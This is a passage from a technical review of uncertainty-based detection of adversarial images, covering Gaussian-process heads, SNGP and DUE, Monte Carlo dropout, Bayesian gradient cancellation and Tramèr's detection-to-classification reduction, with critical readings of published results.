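An ordinary final layer, a linear classifier followed by softmax, divides the feature space with flat boundaries. Its confidence increases with distance from the boundary, even in regions without training data. With a Gaussian-process head, by contrast, all ten functions of a ten-class model return to the same prior far from the inducing points. Each function is then equally likely to be the highest, so every class gets a probability of 0.1 and the predictive entropy reaches its maximum, $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

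The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in this model than in an ensemble. A single draw of the functions always gives nearly all the probability to one class, because $\beta$ is the same for every image. The draws therefore disagree about a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, just as they disagree about an unfamiliar image. Mutual information, which is supposed to measure only epistemic uncertainty, will be high for both.

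On MNIST, the hybrid could be trained from scratch and generally made fewer errors than the plain network, especially with little training data. An RBF kernel gave better probabilities than a linear one at about the same error rate. On CIFAR-10, where the network had 40 layers, Bradshaw and colleagues couldn't train the hybrid from scratch. They first trained the network with an ordinary softmax layer for 225 or 300 of the 500 passes through the data, then replaced that layer with a Gaussian process for the rest. The network therefore learned its features mainly with a classifier that doesn't use distance.

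### Feature collapse

The hybrid's variance depends on distance in feature space, so it can miss an unusual image if the features leave out what makes it unusual. Suppose a network learns to tell circles from squares using only grey training pictures. It can discard colour without losing accuracy. If it does, a bright red circle gets the same features as a grey one. Its distance from the training data in feature space is then 0 and its variance about 0.01, as in the table above, although in pixel space it might lie three length-scales away with a variance of 1.00.

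In feature collapse, a network maps unfamiliar images onto the features of familiar ones, so a Gaussian process that uses those features cannot measure the distance between them. Training encourages this because the loss falls when images of the same class are close together and those of different classes are far apart, while the training set contains no unfamiliar images for the network to learn to keep separate. A Gaussian-process head on an unrestricted network may therefore be as confident about unfamiliar inputs as the softmax layer it replaced.

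### How SNGP and DUE restrict the network

Two well-known methods, SNGP and DUE, counter feature collapse by limiting how much the network can shrink or stretch distances. Jeremiah Liu and colleagues at Google introduced SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) in 2020, and Joost van Amersfoort and colleagues at Oxford introduced DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) in 2021. Both use residual networks, in which each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$ and outputs $h(x) = x + g(x)$.

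They also apply spectral normalisation to the weights. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and the method scales the matrix down whenever this factor exceeds a chosen limit. Suppose this keeps $g$ from stretching any distance by more than a factor $\alpha < 1$. By the triangle inequality,

$$(1-\alpha)\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\|x - x'\|.$$

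The left-hand inequality rules out collapse, because two different inputs can't have the same features. The right-hand one keeps small changes in the input from causing huge changes in the features.

The guarantee weakens with depth. After ten blocks with $\alpha = 0.5$, the network may shrink a distance by a factor of a thousand or stretch it by a factor of 58. The guarantee also covers only blocks whose output has at least as many dimensions as their input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a network that reduces them to a few hundred features has to map some different images to the same point. Spectral normalisation makes collapse less likely in practice, but can't rule it out for a whole image classifier.

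The two methods differ in the head. DUE uses inducing points, so it is close to Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid with a restricted network underneath. SNGP approximates the RBF kernel with a large set of fixed random cosine functions of the features, $\phi(x)$, which reduces the Gaussian process to a linear model with uncertain weights. The variance for a class is then

$$v(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Big(I + \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\, \phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top\Big)^{-1} \phi(x),$$

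where $p_n$ is the probability that the trained model gives that class on training image $n$. As in an exact Gaussian process, the variance falls where there are similar training images. Each one counts in proportion to $p_n(1-p_n)$, so an image that the model classifies with near-certainty reduces the variance very little.

Both methods are designed to preserve distance in pixel space, or something close to it. This helps with images that are far from the training set in pixels but have features similar to those of training images. An adversarial image is close to a real one in pixels, so preserving that distance gives no particular reason to expect the head to be uncertain about it.

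*Beyond a Single Signal* (Ray, 2026) combines several signals instead of relying on one variance. It pairs a spectrally normalised network with an ordinary one and adds an ensemble of five spectrally normalised networks. The detector computes eight scores from these networks, including density, distance and ensemble uncertainty, and averages those that work best for each test set. Ray partly reverses the reasoning behind SNGP by treating spectral normalisation as a source of stability and using the ordinary network to preserve distances. Compared with 12 other methods, the detector had the highest average ROC-AUC on 11 of 12 kinds of anomaly.

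This doesn't show that the combination has superseded SNGP or DUE for adversarial images. The image anomalies were inverted brightness, blur and a red tint, none of them optimised to fool a classifier. The image experiments also used features from a frozen, pre-trained network, so any collapse inside that network had already happened before the normalised part. The scores were also chosen separately for each test set, an advantage that a detector receiving one unknown image at a time would not have.

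The table sets the methods side by side, with the two kinds of Gaussian-process head in separate rows because their weaknesses differ.

| Method | What varies | What raises the uncertainty | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units of one network are on | Predictions that change when units drop out | Unfamiliar inputs on which overlapping sub-networks agree |
| Deep ensemble | Random starting weights and data order | Disagreement between separately trained networks | Errors that all members share |
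| Gaussian process on unrestricted features | Functions that fit the training data | Distance from inducing points in feature space | Unfamiliar images with familiar features |
| SNGP and DUE | Functions that fit the training data | Distance in features that roughly preserve input distance | Images close to the training data with a wrong prediction |

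## What theory predicts about uncertainty on adversarial images

Dropout, ensembles and Gaussian processes can report low uncertainty in regions where it should be high, but this matters only if attacks move images into those regions. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, attacks move images off the manifold of natural images, so a good uncertainty estimate should be high for them. But the hypothesis doesn't specify how far the images move or what they end up near, and both affect the uncertainty estimate.

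### Where an attacked image can end up

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a cat as a dog. Feinman and colleagues treat each class as a separate surface and assume that the attacked image is on neither the cat surface nor the dog surface. They distinguish three cases. The image may have crossed the decision boundary but still be far from the dog surface. It may be well past the boundary and close to the dog surface, for instance in a pocket where the surface bends around it. Or it may be close to the boundary and to both surfaces.

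Epistemic uncertainty should rise far from the dog surface, because a Gaussian process returns to its prior variance there and the members of an ensemble have no shared data to make them agree. Predictive entropy should rise near the boundary because the two labels are about equally probable, but mutual information will rise there only if the sampled models put the boundary in different places. There is no reason to expect either to rise in the pocket, since the image is close to real dogs and far from the boundary, and a Gaussian process's variance doesn't depend on whether the label is right.

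An attacker using the basic iterative method has some choice between these positions. When Feinman and colleagues stopped the attack as soon as the label changed, the dropout variance was higher than for the original on 83.4% of CIFAR-10 images. When they continued well past that point, it was higher on only 4.0%. Low variance is what we would expect if the images had reached the pocket, but the paper's density estimates suggest that most had not. For 98.8% of the images from the longer attack, training images of the predicted class were less dense around the image in feature space than around the original. If the estimates are right, most of these images had moved into less familiar territory and the dropout variance fell anyway, which would be a failure of dropout rather than of the hypothesis.

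The evidence for the hypothesis itself is mixed. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018), the same two people as Smith and Gal but in a separate paper, made a synthetic version of MNIST in which they could calculate how probable any image was. A generative network turned points in a plane into pictures of 0s, 1s and 4s, and they chose the distribution of the points. As a gradient attack altered the pictures, their probability density fell, even while they still resembled the originals. This was an easy test to pass because the digits lay on a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional pixel space, where almost any change, including random noise, leads off the surface.

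Gal and Smith also discuss a counterexample by Gilmer and colleagues, in which the data are points on two concentric spheres, one for each class. Gilmer's group trained a network on 50 million of these points and still found points on the spheres that it misclassified. Adversarial examples can therefore exist on the data manifold, where a detector based on distance from the manifold cannot detect them.

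### The ceiling on mutual information

Even off the manifold, an attack can keep the uncertainty scores low by making the model confident, since mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy. If the predicted class has an average probability of $1-\delta$, the predictive entropy is highest when the other $C-1$ classes share $\delta$ equally. Mutual information therefore can't exceed

$$-(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta) - \delta \log\frac{\delta}{C-1}.$$

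With ten classes, predictive entropy can be at most 0.545 nats at a confidence of 0.9, 0.078 at 0.99 and 0.010 at 0.999. Smith and Gal argue that attacks lower the entropy as a side effect of moving probability to a wrong label.

The argument has two weaknesses. With two classes, any probability removed from "cat" goes to "dog", but with ten, an untargeted attack can bring the correct label's probability close to zero and leave the rest spread over several wrong labels. The ceiling on uncertainty also depends on the prediction averaged over the dropout samples. An attack computed on a network with every unit switched on may reach a probability of 0.99 in that network while the dropout samples still disagree.

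Mutual information can rise during an attack even as its ceiling, the predictive entropy, falls. A clean image on which all the samples agree might have a mutual information of 0.001, and an attacked one at 0.05 would stand out even if its ceiling was 0.078. But the attacker can narrow this gap by pushing the confidence higher.

The same limit also helps the defender, because the average prediction can't be confident where the sampled models disagree strongly. An attacker who needs a confident wrong answer therefore has to find an image on which nearly all the sampled models make the same mistake.

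### From mutual information to softmax variance

Feinman and colleagues used the variance of the sampled probabilities as their score, as did several other groups. To see how this relates to mutual information, write the latter as a sum over classes:

$$I = \sum_c \left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_{ic}\log p_{ic} - \bar p_c \log \bar p_c\right].$$

Smith and Gal's approximation, mentioned earlier, replaces $\log p$ with $p - 1$. The terms that are linear in the probabilities cancel, because $\bar p_c$ is the average of the $p_{ic}$, and what remains is

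$$I \approx \sum_c \left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_{ic}^2 - \bar p_c^2\right] = \sum_c v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the variance of class $c$'s probability across the samples. This is the softmax variance multiplied by the number of classes. The replacement is poor for small probabilities. At $p = 0.01$ the logarithm is −4.6, while $p - 1$ is only −0.99.

Expanding $p \log p$ around each class's own average gives a sharper result. The first derivative is $\log p + 1$ and the second is $1/p$, so

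$$p_{ic}\log p_{ic} \approx \bar p_c \log \bar p_c + (\log \bar p_c + 1)(p_{ic} - \bar p_c) + \frac{(p_{ic} - \bar p_c)^2}{2\bar p_c}.$$

The middle term averages to zero over the samples, which leaves

$$I \approx \sum_c \frac{v_c}{2\bar p_c}.$$

Dividing by the mean makes a large difference when the model is confident. The table compares two pairs of sampled predictions with the same spread.

| Two sampled predictions | Exact mutual information | Sum of variances | Variances over twice the mean |
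|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.03) | 0.0027 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 |

Softmax variance is identical for the two pairs, while mutual information is 13 times as high for the confident pair. Mutual information gives much more weight to small disagreements about an improbable class, so it should be the better score against attacks that end in confident predictions. The advantage is only relative, because softmax variance is also bounded. The variance of a probability with mean $\bar p_c$ can't exceed $\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)$, so with two classes and an average prediction of (0.99, 0.01), the softmax variance is at most 0.0099.

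### Gal and Smith's conditions

If a confident error requires agreement among the sampled models, a model that becomes uncertain quickly enough away from its training data should make no confident errors. Gal and Smith turned this idea into a theorem. They consider two classes and call a prediction confident if one class has a probability above $1-\tau$, with $\tau = 0.1$ as an example. Their definition of an adversarial example covers small changes that turn one confident prediction into a different one, and meaningless images that receive a confident label. A wrong prediction with low confidence doesn't count, so the theorem assumes the system rejects uncertain images.

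The theorem has two conditions. First, the model must give the right label, with certainty, to every training image and to every version of it produced by a label-preserving transformation, such as shifting a digit sideways. Because the model's output is continuous, each of these images then has a small ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and the label doesn't change. Second, mutual information must exceed $H(\tau)$ everywhere outside these balls, where $H(\tau)$ is the entropy of the prediction $(1-\tau, \tau)$ and equals 0.325 for $\tau = 0.1$.

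The proof has two cases. Inside a ball, the prediction matches the correct prediction for the image at the centre. Outside the balls, mutual information exceeds $H(\tau)$. Predictive entropy is at least as high as mutual information, so neither class can have a probability above $1-\tau$.

A model could easily satisfy the second condition alone by recognising copies of its training images and rejecting everything else. The first condition is meant to ensure that the model also accepts new images of the right kind. On the concentric spheres, for example, a model that ignores rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to cover every other point.

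Gal and Smith say they haven't proved that such a model exists, and real networks don't fully meet either condition. Nobody can list every transformation that leaves a photograph's label unchanged, and a convolutional network builds in only some of them. Gal and Smith take low uncertainty on ordinary test images as a sign that networks capture enough of these transformations in practice. This is weak evidence, because ordinary test images aren't chosen to reveal the transformations a network has missed, and a network can do well on these images while misclassifying slightly altered copies of most of them.

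They see the second condition as the main obstacle, since practical approximations to Bayesian inference don't raise the uncertainty fast enough. To show this, they compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method whose samples approach the true posterior. On a two-dimensional map of MNIST images, dropout had "holes", regions far from the training data where its mutual information was close to zero but HMC's was not. They searched for these holes without gradients and generated meaningless images that the dropout network labelled with more than 90% probability. Combining dropout networks trained from several random starts closed some of the holes.

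HMC came much closer to the ideal. On the synthetic digits, an iterative attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 changed the HMC network's label in 14% of cases, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%. However, Gal and Smith calculated the gradient at each step from a single network, newly drawn from the posterior. An attack that averaged the gradient over many networks at each step would have been a harder test.

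### Gradients that cancel

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, asked whether a gradient attack on a Bayesian network would find anything to follow. Their theorem covers a very large, fully trained Bayesian neural network with unlimited data. At almost every point $x$ on the data manifold,

$$\big\langle \nabla_x L(x, \omega) \big\rangle_{p(\omega \mid D)} = 0,$$

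where the angle brackets mean an average over the posterior given the data $D$. FGSM and PGD on a Bayesian network move along this average, so at such a point they have no direction to take.

In the limit, the loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, so it is constant along the surface and any gradient must be perpendicular to it. Carbone and colleagues show that for each network that fits the data, there is another with the same predictions on the manifold and the opposite gradient at the point under attack. If the prior favours neither network, the two have equal posterior probability and their gradients cancel.

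A model with two inputs shows the mechanism. Let the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = g(x_1) + a x_2$. Since $x_2$ is zero for every training point, the data don't constrain $a$. A single network might end training with $a = 3$, and an attacker could then shift its output by 3 for every unit of $x_2$. With a prior on $a$ that is symmetric about zero, the posterior gives $a = 3$ and $a = -3$ the same probability, so the average slope is zero. If $a$ has a standard deviation of $s$, the outputs of the posterior samples at height $x_2$ have a standard deviation of $s|x_2|$. In this model, the average prediction stays the same as the input leaves the data manifold, but the uncertainty rises, and a detector can use that rise to flag the input.

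Dropout on the same model would sample $a = 3$ and $a = 0$ but never $a = -3$. The average slope stays positive, and FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so the attack would go in the same direction as before. An ensemble does better because different random starts can give $a$ either sign. With five independent members, though, the average slope is typically about 45% that of a single network.

Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture. It requires every network to have an opposite that is equally probable under the posterior. They prove the cancellation for infinitely wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes, on the assumption that the manifold is a flat subspace. The mean of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of kernel values. For an RBF kernel,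 the slope of $k(x, x')$ in a direction $u$ is proportional to $u \cdot (x - x')$. If $x$ and all the training points lie in the subspace and $u$ is at right angles to it, this product is zero for every training point. On a curved manifold, the differences $x - x'$ aren't all at right angles to $u$, but Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately, because for many kernels only nearby points have much influence.

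In a finite network, the gradient shrinks but does not vanish. Bortolussi and colleagues trained small networks on data along a line in a plane. With HMC, the average slope perpendicular to the line fell from 0.056 with 16 hidden units to 0.013 with 512. With ordinary training, it fell from 0.43 to 0.12. They acknowledge that even a tiny gradient can guide FGSM if its sign is informative.

A zero gradient at the clean image also doesn't guarantee that the loss stays low nearby, and PGD usually starts from a random point near the image. The theorem requires the true posterior, which nobody can compute for a large network, and it covers only attacks that use gradients. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) accept the theory but trace the results of the supporting experiments to coding errors. They also recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction, which is generally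 stronger than averaging the gradients of the separate networks.

### Guarantees for Gaussian processes

A failed attack does not rule out a successful one, but for Gaussian processes it is sometimes possible to calculate a limit on what any attack could achieve within a given region. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) bounds the probability that the prediction stays within a chosen distance of its original value at every point of a region around a test input. The bound uses the Borell–TIS inequality, which limits how far the highest value of a Gaussian process over a region is likely to exceed its own average. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2019) computes the lowest and highest values that a class probability can take in the region.

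With two classes, limits of this kind can also guarantee detection. Suppose the calculation shows that the wrong class can't get a probability above 0.7 anywhere in the region. Any misclassified image there then has a wrong-class probability between 0.5 and 0.7, so its predictive entropy is at least 0.611. A detector with a threshold just below 0.611 would catch every such image, whatever attack produced it.

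These guarantees cover much smaller problems than detectors usually face. Cardelli and colleagues applied theirs to a Gaussian-process regression problem and to a fully connected network on MNIST, which they treated as a Gaussian process in the infinite-width limit. Blaas and colleagues used a synthetic dataset with two inputs, a spam dataset and a subset of MNIST. They found that more accurate approximations to the posterior gave more robust classifiers, which is a reason for caution about rougher approximations that save computation. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (2021) presents a framework for computing such guarantees and compares them with robustness estimates from attacks, including in settings where the attack-based estimates fail.

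None of this carries over automatically to a Gaussian-process head on a deep network. The guarantee would apply to a region of feature space, so one would also need to know how far a change in the pixels can move the features. In the earlier example of ten residual blocks with $\alpha = 0.5$, the spectrally normalised network could still stretch distances by a factor of 58, so a guarantee for features within a radius $r$ would cover pixel changes only up to $r/58$.

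### Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it is to detect adversarial images than to classify them correctly. Detection is often presented as the easier task because the system only has to notice that something is wrong. He defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts and correctly labels $x$, and either rejects or correctly labels every other image within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

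One can use such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects an image. Given an image $\hat x$, the classifier runs the detector and outputs the detector's label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for an image that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

Suppose $\hat x$ is an attacked version of $x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. The search is bound to find something, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Whatever image $x'$ the search finds,

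$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The detector is robust at that distance, so its label for $x'$ is correct. A detector robust at $\epsilon$ therefore yields a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, with no more errors than the detector. The argument resembles one from coding theory, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

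Tramèr also proved the converse. Rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within $\epsilon/2$ of it turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. But the detector's accuracy on clean images may fall to the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

Neither construction is practical, because both require an exhaustive search of the space around each image, and no one knows an efficient way to do this with a neural network. But the search doesn't need any more training data, and Tramèr argues that this matters most because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. For example, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the CIFAR-10 training images, while accuracy on attacked test images is much lower. Tramèr doesn't claim to have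 ruled out that unlimited computation at test time would help.

Researchers can use the reduction to check a detection result against the better-tested literature on robust classification. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data labelled about 79% of images correctly under $L_\infty$ attacks of 4/255. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, far beyond anything known at the time.

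Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors. Where a paper didn't report robust accuracy, he estimated it conservatively by subtracting the clean error, the false-positive rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a more robust classifier than the best one available. The claimed robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% for $L_2$ attacks of size 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that size. For Feinman and colleagues' detector, which combines dropout variance with feature density, the figure was at least 43% at size 2.7, compared with 36% for the best classifier at half that size.

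Those figures need careful reading because the reduction applies to robustness against every possible attack within the limit, while most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case, but the results may be correct for the attacks tested and still provide almost no evidence about the worst case. For example, catching 95% of FGSM images implies nothing about classification, since FGSM tries only one point in the region. A ROC-AUC value alone can't be converted into robust accuracy either.

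The reduction implies that a detector based on dropout, ensembles or Gaussian processes would need a breakthrough to achieve a strong result against the worst attack, though not against attacks that ignore the detector. The same is true of Gal and Smith's ideal network. If somebody built one that accepted ordinary photographs and rejected or correctly labelled every image within $\epsilon$ of them, it would also provide a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$. Making uncertainty estimates good enough for this would therefore mean solving much of the classification problem that detection was meant to avoid.

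## Monte Carlo dropout tested against attacks that ignore the detector

Tramèr's reduction concerns the worst attack within a limit. Early experiments on Monte Carlo dropout used a much easier test. Researchers attacked only the classifier, then checked whether dropout uncertainty was higher on the resulting images than on ordinary ones. It often was, but the exceptions matter more because they occurred even though the attacker was not trying to avoid detection.

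### Dropout variance combined with a density score

Feinman and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, on MNIST, a slightly larger version of it on SVHN, and a 12-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The networks labelled 98.7%, 92.2% and 82.6% of clean test images correctly. At test time, the researchers ran each image through its network 50 times with a dropout rate of 0.5 and used the variance of the softmax outputs as the uncertainty score. They left out weight decay because dropout already discourages overfitting. This also removes a term from the objective that Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian interpretation of dropout relies on, so the score is best understood as a measure of how sensitive the network's output is to dropping units.

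Their detector adds a second score, an estimate of how densely the training images of the predicted class surround the new image in feature space. If $\phi(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer and $X_t$ the set of training images with the predicted label $t$, the score is

$$\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. This resembles the kernel in a Gaussian process more than it resembles dropout, with one useful difference. A Gaussian process's variance is low wherever there are training images of any class, but this score counts only images with the predicted label. If an attacked cat still has the features of a cat and the network calls it a dog, the score will be low.

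They attacked only test images that the network had labelled correctly. They used the shorter version of BIM, which stops when the label changes, and the longer version, which continues well past that point. The other attacks were FGSM, the $L_0$ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels chosen for their effect on the target class. The negatives were clean images and copies with random noise as large as the adversarial change. For the two attacks that alter few pixels, the noisy copies had the same number of pixels flipped at random.

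Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with a logistic regression. Its ROC-AUC over all the attacks was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. They also plotted ROC curves for dropout variance alone and found that the combination did better than either score, but their table of ROC-AUC values covers only the combination.

The abstract calls the method "oblivious to the attack algorithm", which is true of the two scores but not of the finished detector, because the regression was fitted using training images attacked with the same four methods as in the test. A regression with two inputs can't memorise much about an attack, but it does learn how much weight to give each score and whether a high or a low value is suspicious.

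### When the attack continues past the decision boundary

Dropout variance did not always rise, so the direction of change matters. For each attack on CIFAR-10, the table gives the share of images on which each score moved in the expected direction and the ROC-AUC of the combined detector.

| Attack | Dropout variance rose | Density fell | Combined ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.722 |
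| BIM, stopped when the label changed | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.811 |
| BIM, continued well past that point | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.954 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.915 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.922 |

The longer BIM attack has the highest ROC-AUC in the table, but dropout variance rose on only 4.0% of its images, so most of the detection must have come from the density score. The regression may also have learned to treat low variance as a sign of attack, since it could give that score a negative weight. A detector that used only high dropout variance to reject images would probably have rejected clean images more often than these attacked ones. Compared with noisy copies, the attacked images had higher variance in only 3.6% of cases.

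The attack's average $L_2$ change of 2.14 was not unusually large. Spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 0.039 per value, or 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, a little above the usual limit of 8. The ceiling on softmax variance in confident predictions probably explains the effect. On MNIST the effect was weaker. Variance still rose on 60.7% of the images from the longer attack, but it exceeded the noisy copy's variance on only 35.6%.

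In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) tracked the same effect as the attack grew stronger. For a single image under BIM, the uncertainty scores rose until the size limit was just large enough to change the label, then fell as the network became confident in the wrong answer. They then tested five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), again with 50 dropout passes and with clean and noisy negatives.

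To cover the range where uncertainty fails, they added a closeness score. They trained a second network to recover the original label from the last-layer features of clean, noisy and BIM-attacked training images. The score is the probability this second network assigns to the label the classifier chose. If the classifier labels an attacked 7 as a 3 and the second network still predicts a 7, the score is close to zero.

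| Dataset and BIM limit (scale 0 to 1) | Dropout variance | Closeness | All scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On MNIST, the ROC-AUC of dropout variance fell from 0.93 to 0.60 as the limit rose, and closeness made up for the loss. PGD gave almost the same figures, but under the Carlini–Wagner attack dropout variance scored 0.97 at the smaller limit and 0.98 at the larger. That attack looks for the smallest change that works, so a looser limit doesn't necessarily push the image further past the boundary.

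The CIFAR-10 rows are harder to explain. A limit of 0.04 is about the size of Feinman and colleagues' longer attack, yet dropout variance reached a ROC-AUC of 0.89, where their result would suggest a value well below 0.5. Differences in the networks and attack settings might explain this, as might the way Tuna and colleagues scored the detectors. They also used logistic regression, and if they fitted one to each score separately, a high ROC-AUC could mean that attacked images had unusually low variance. However, a few of their single-score values are below 0.5, one of them 0.33, and a regression fitted to the direction of the data would seldom produce such values. The published ROC-AUC values alone aren't enough to determine the cause.

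Their abstract claims ROC-AUC scores of up to 99% "regardless of the attack algorithm", but on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, all five scores together reached only 0.71 and 0.72 at the two limits. Closeness alone was hardly better than guessing, at 0.53 and 0.55. On CIFAR-10, the detector did best against BIM, the attack used to train it, and PGD, which is nearly the same attack. It generalized better to other attacks on MNIST, where at the larger limit it reached 0.98 against Carlini–Wagner and 0.97 against DeepFool, both of which look for a minimal change.

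### Rising uncertainty on handwritten digits

Two other early studies, both on MNIST, found a more consistent rise in uncertainty. In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal (2017) tried to correct a known weakness of dropout as variational inference. Variational inference minimises a KL divergence that penalises the approximation for covering weights that the true posterior rules out, but not for leaving out weights that the posterior allows. As a result, the approximation tends to be too narrow and the model too confident.

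Alpha-divergences are a family of alternatives with a parameter $\alpha$ that adjusts this trade-off. With dropout, changing the divergence amounts to changing the training loss. If $p_k(y_n)$ is the probability of the correct label for example $n$ in the $k$th of $K$ dropout passes, the new loss is

$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_n \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k(y_n)^\alpha\right)$$

plus the usual penalty on the weights. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary dropout loss.

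Suppose two passes assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct label. The loss is 1.20 as $\alpha$ approaches 0, 0.92 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.69 at $\alpha = 1$. If both passes assign 0.5 instead, the loss is 0.69 for every $\alpha$. Ordinary dropout training, which corresponds to $\alpha$ approaching 0, therefore penalizes disagreement between the passes. At $\alpha = 1$ the loss depends only on their average, so they can differ without penalty.

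Li and Gal tested $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.5 and 1 on a network with three fully connected hidden layers, using ten dropout passes at test time. Under FGSM with steps of up to 0.5, the dropout networks stayed more accurate than an ordinary one, especially with $\alpha = 1$, and their predictive entropy rose with the step size. The ordinary network confidently misclassified digits that a person could still read easily. But predictive entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so it could have risen without the dropout passes disagreeing with one another.

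Li and Gal also used an iterative attack to push images of other digits towards the label 0 in steps of 0.01. After 40 steps, the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain, and when they did become confident, the images looked like zeros. That would be the ideal outcome, because an image that a person also reads as a 0 is not an adversarial example. But the evidence is only a few digit images printed in the paper and curves of average entropy, with no ROC-AUC. The result is also hard to reconcile with the fall to 0.60 that Tuna and colleagues measured on MNIST with a convolutional network. Li and Gal present the experiment as a demonstration of their uncertainty estimates and say that much more research on adversarial images is needed.

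Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared Monte Carlo dropout with three other approximations to a Bayesian neural network. They computed FGSM from the gradient of the prediction averaged over 100 samples, the stronger option that Feng and colleagues later recommended. They measured uncertainty with predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of samples that do not predict the most common label. If 70 of 100 samples predict the label 7, the ratio is 0.3. All three scores rose for all four models as the attack grew stronger, and also rose when the adversarial images came from a separately trained network.

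The same scores rose similarly when Rawat and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the digits. They take this as a sign that the models identify attacked images as far from the training data, which fits the off-manifold hypothesis. But a detector whose score rises equally for noise and attacks will also reject harmless noisy images, which are among the negatives in the tests by Feinman and colleagues and by Tuna and colleagues.

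The similarity may also reflect how large the changes were. Rawat and colleagues illustrate it with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and an attack of size 0.5, which is large enough to turn any digit into a grey square. Feinman and colleagues' FGSM images were less distorted, with an average change equivalent to about 0.22 per pixel, and their dropout variance was higher than that of a noisy copy in 79.5% of cases. Dropout can therefore help distinguish an attack from noise, at least on digits. Rawat and colleagues' comparison of four methods is less informative, because only the dropout model was convolutional.

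### Ambiguous digits and meaningless images

Smith and Gal used unattacked images to study what else raises or lowers the scores. They made intermediate images between pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. The first was to average the pixels, which for a 3 and a 7 gives something like a double exposure that no one would write. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and reconstructs the image from it. Averaging two codes and decoding the result usually gives a plausible but ambiguous digit.

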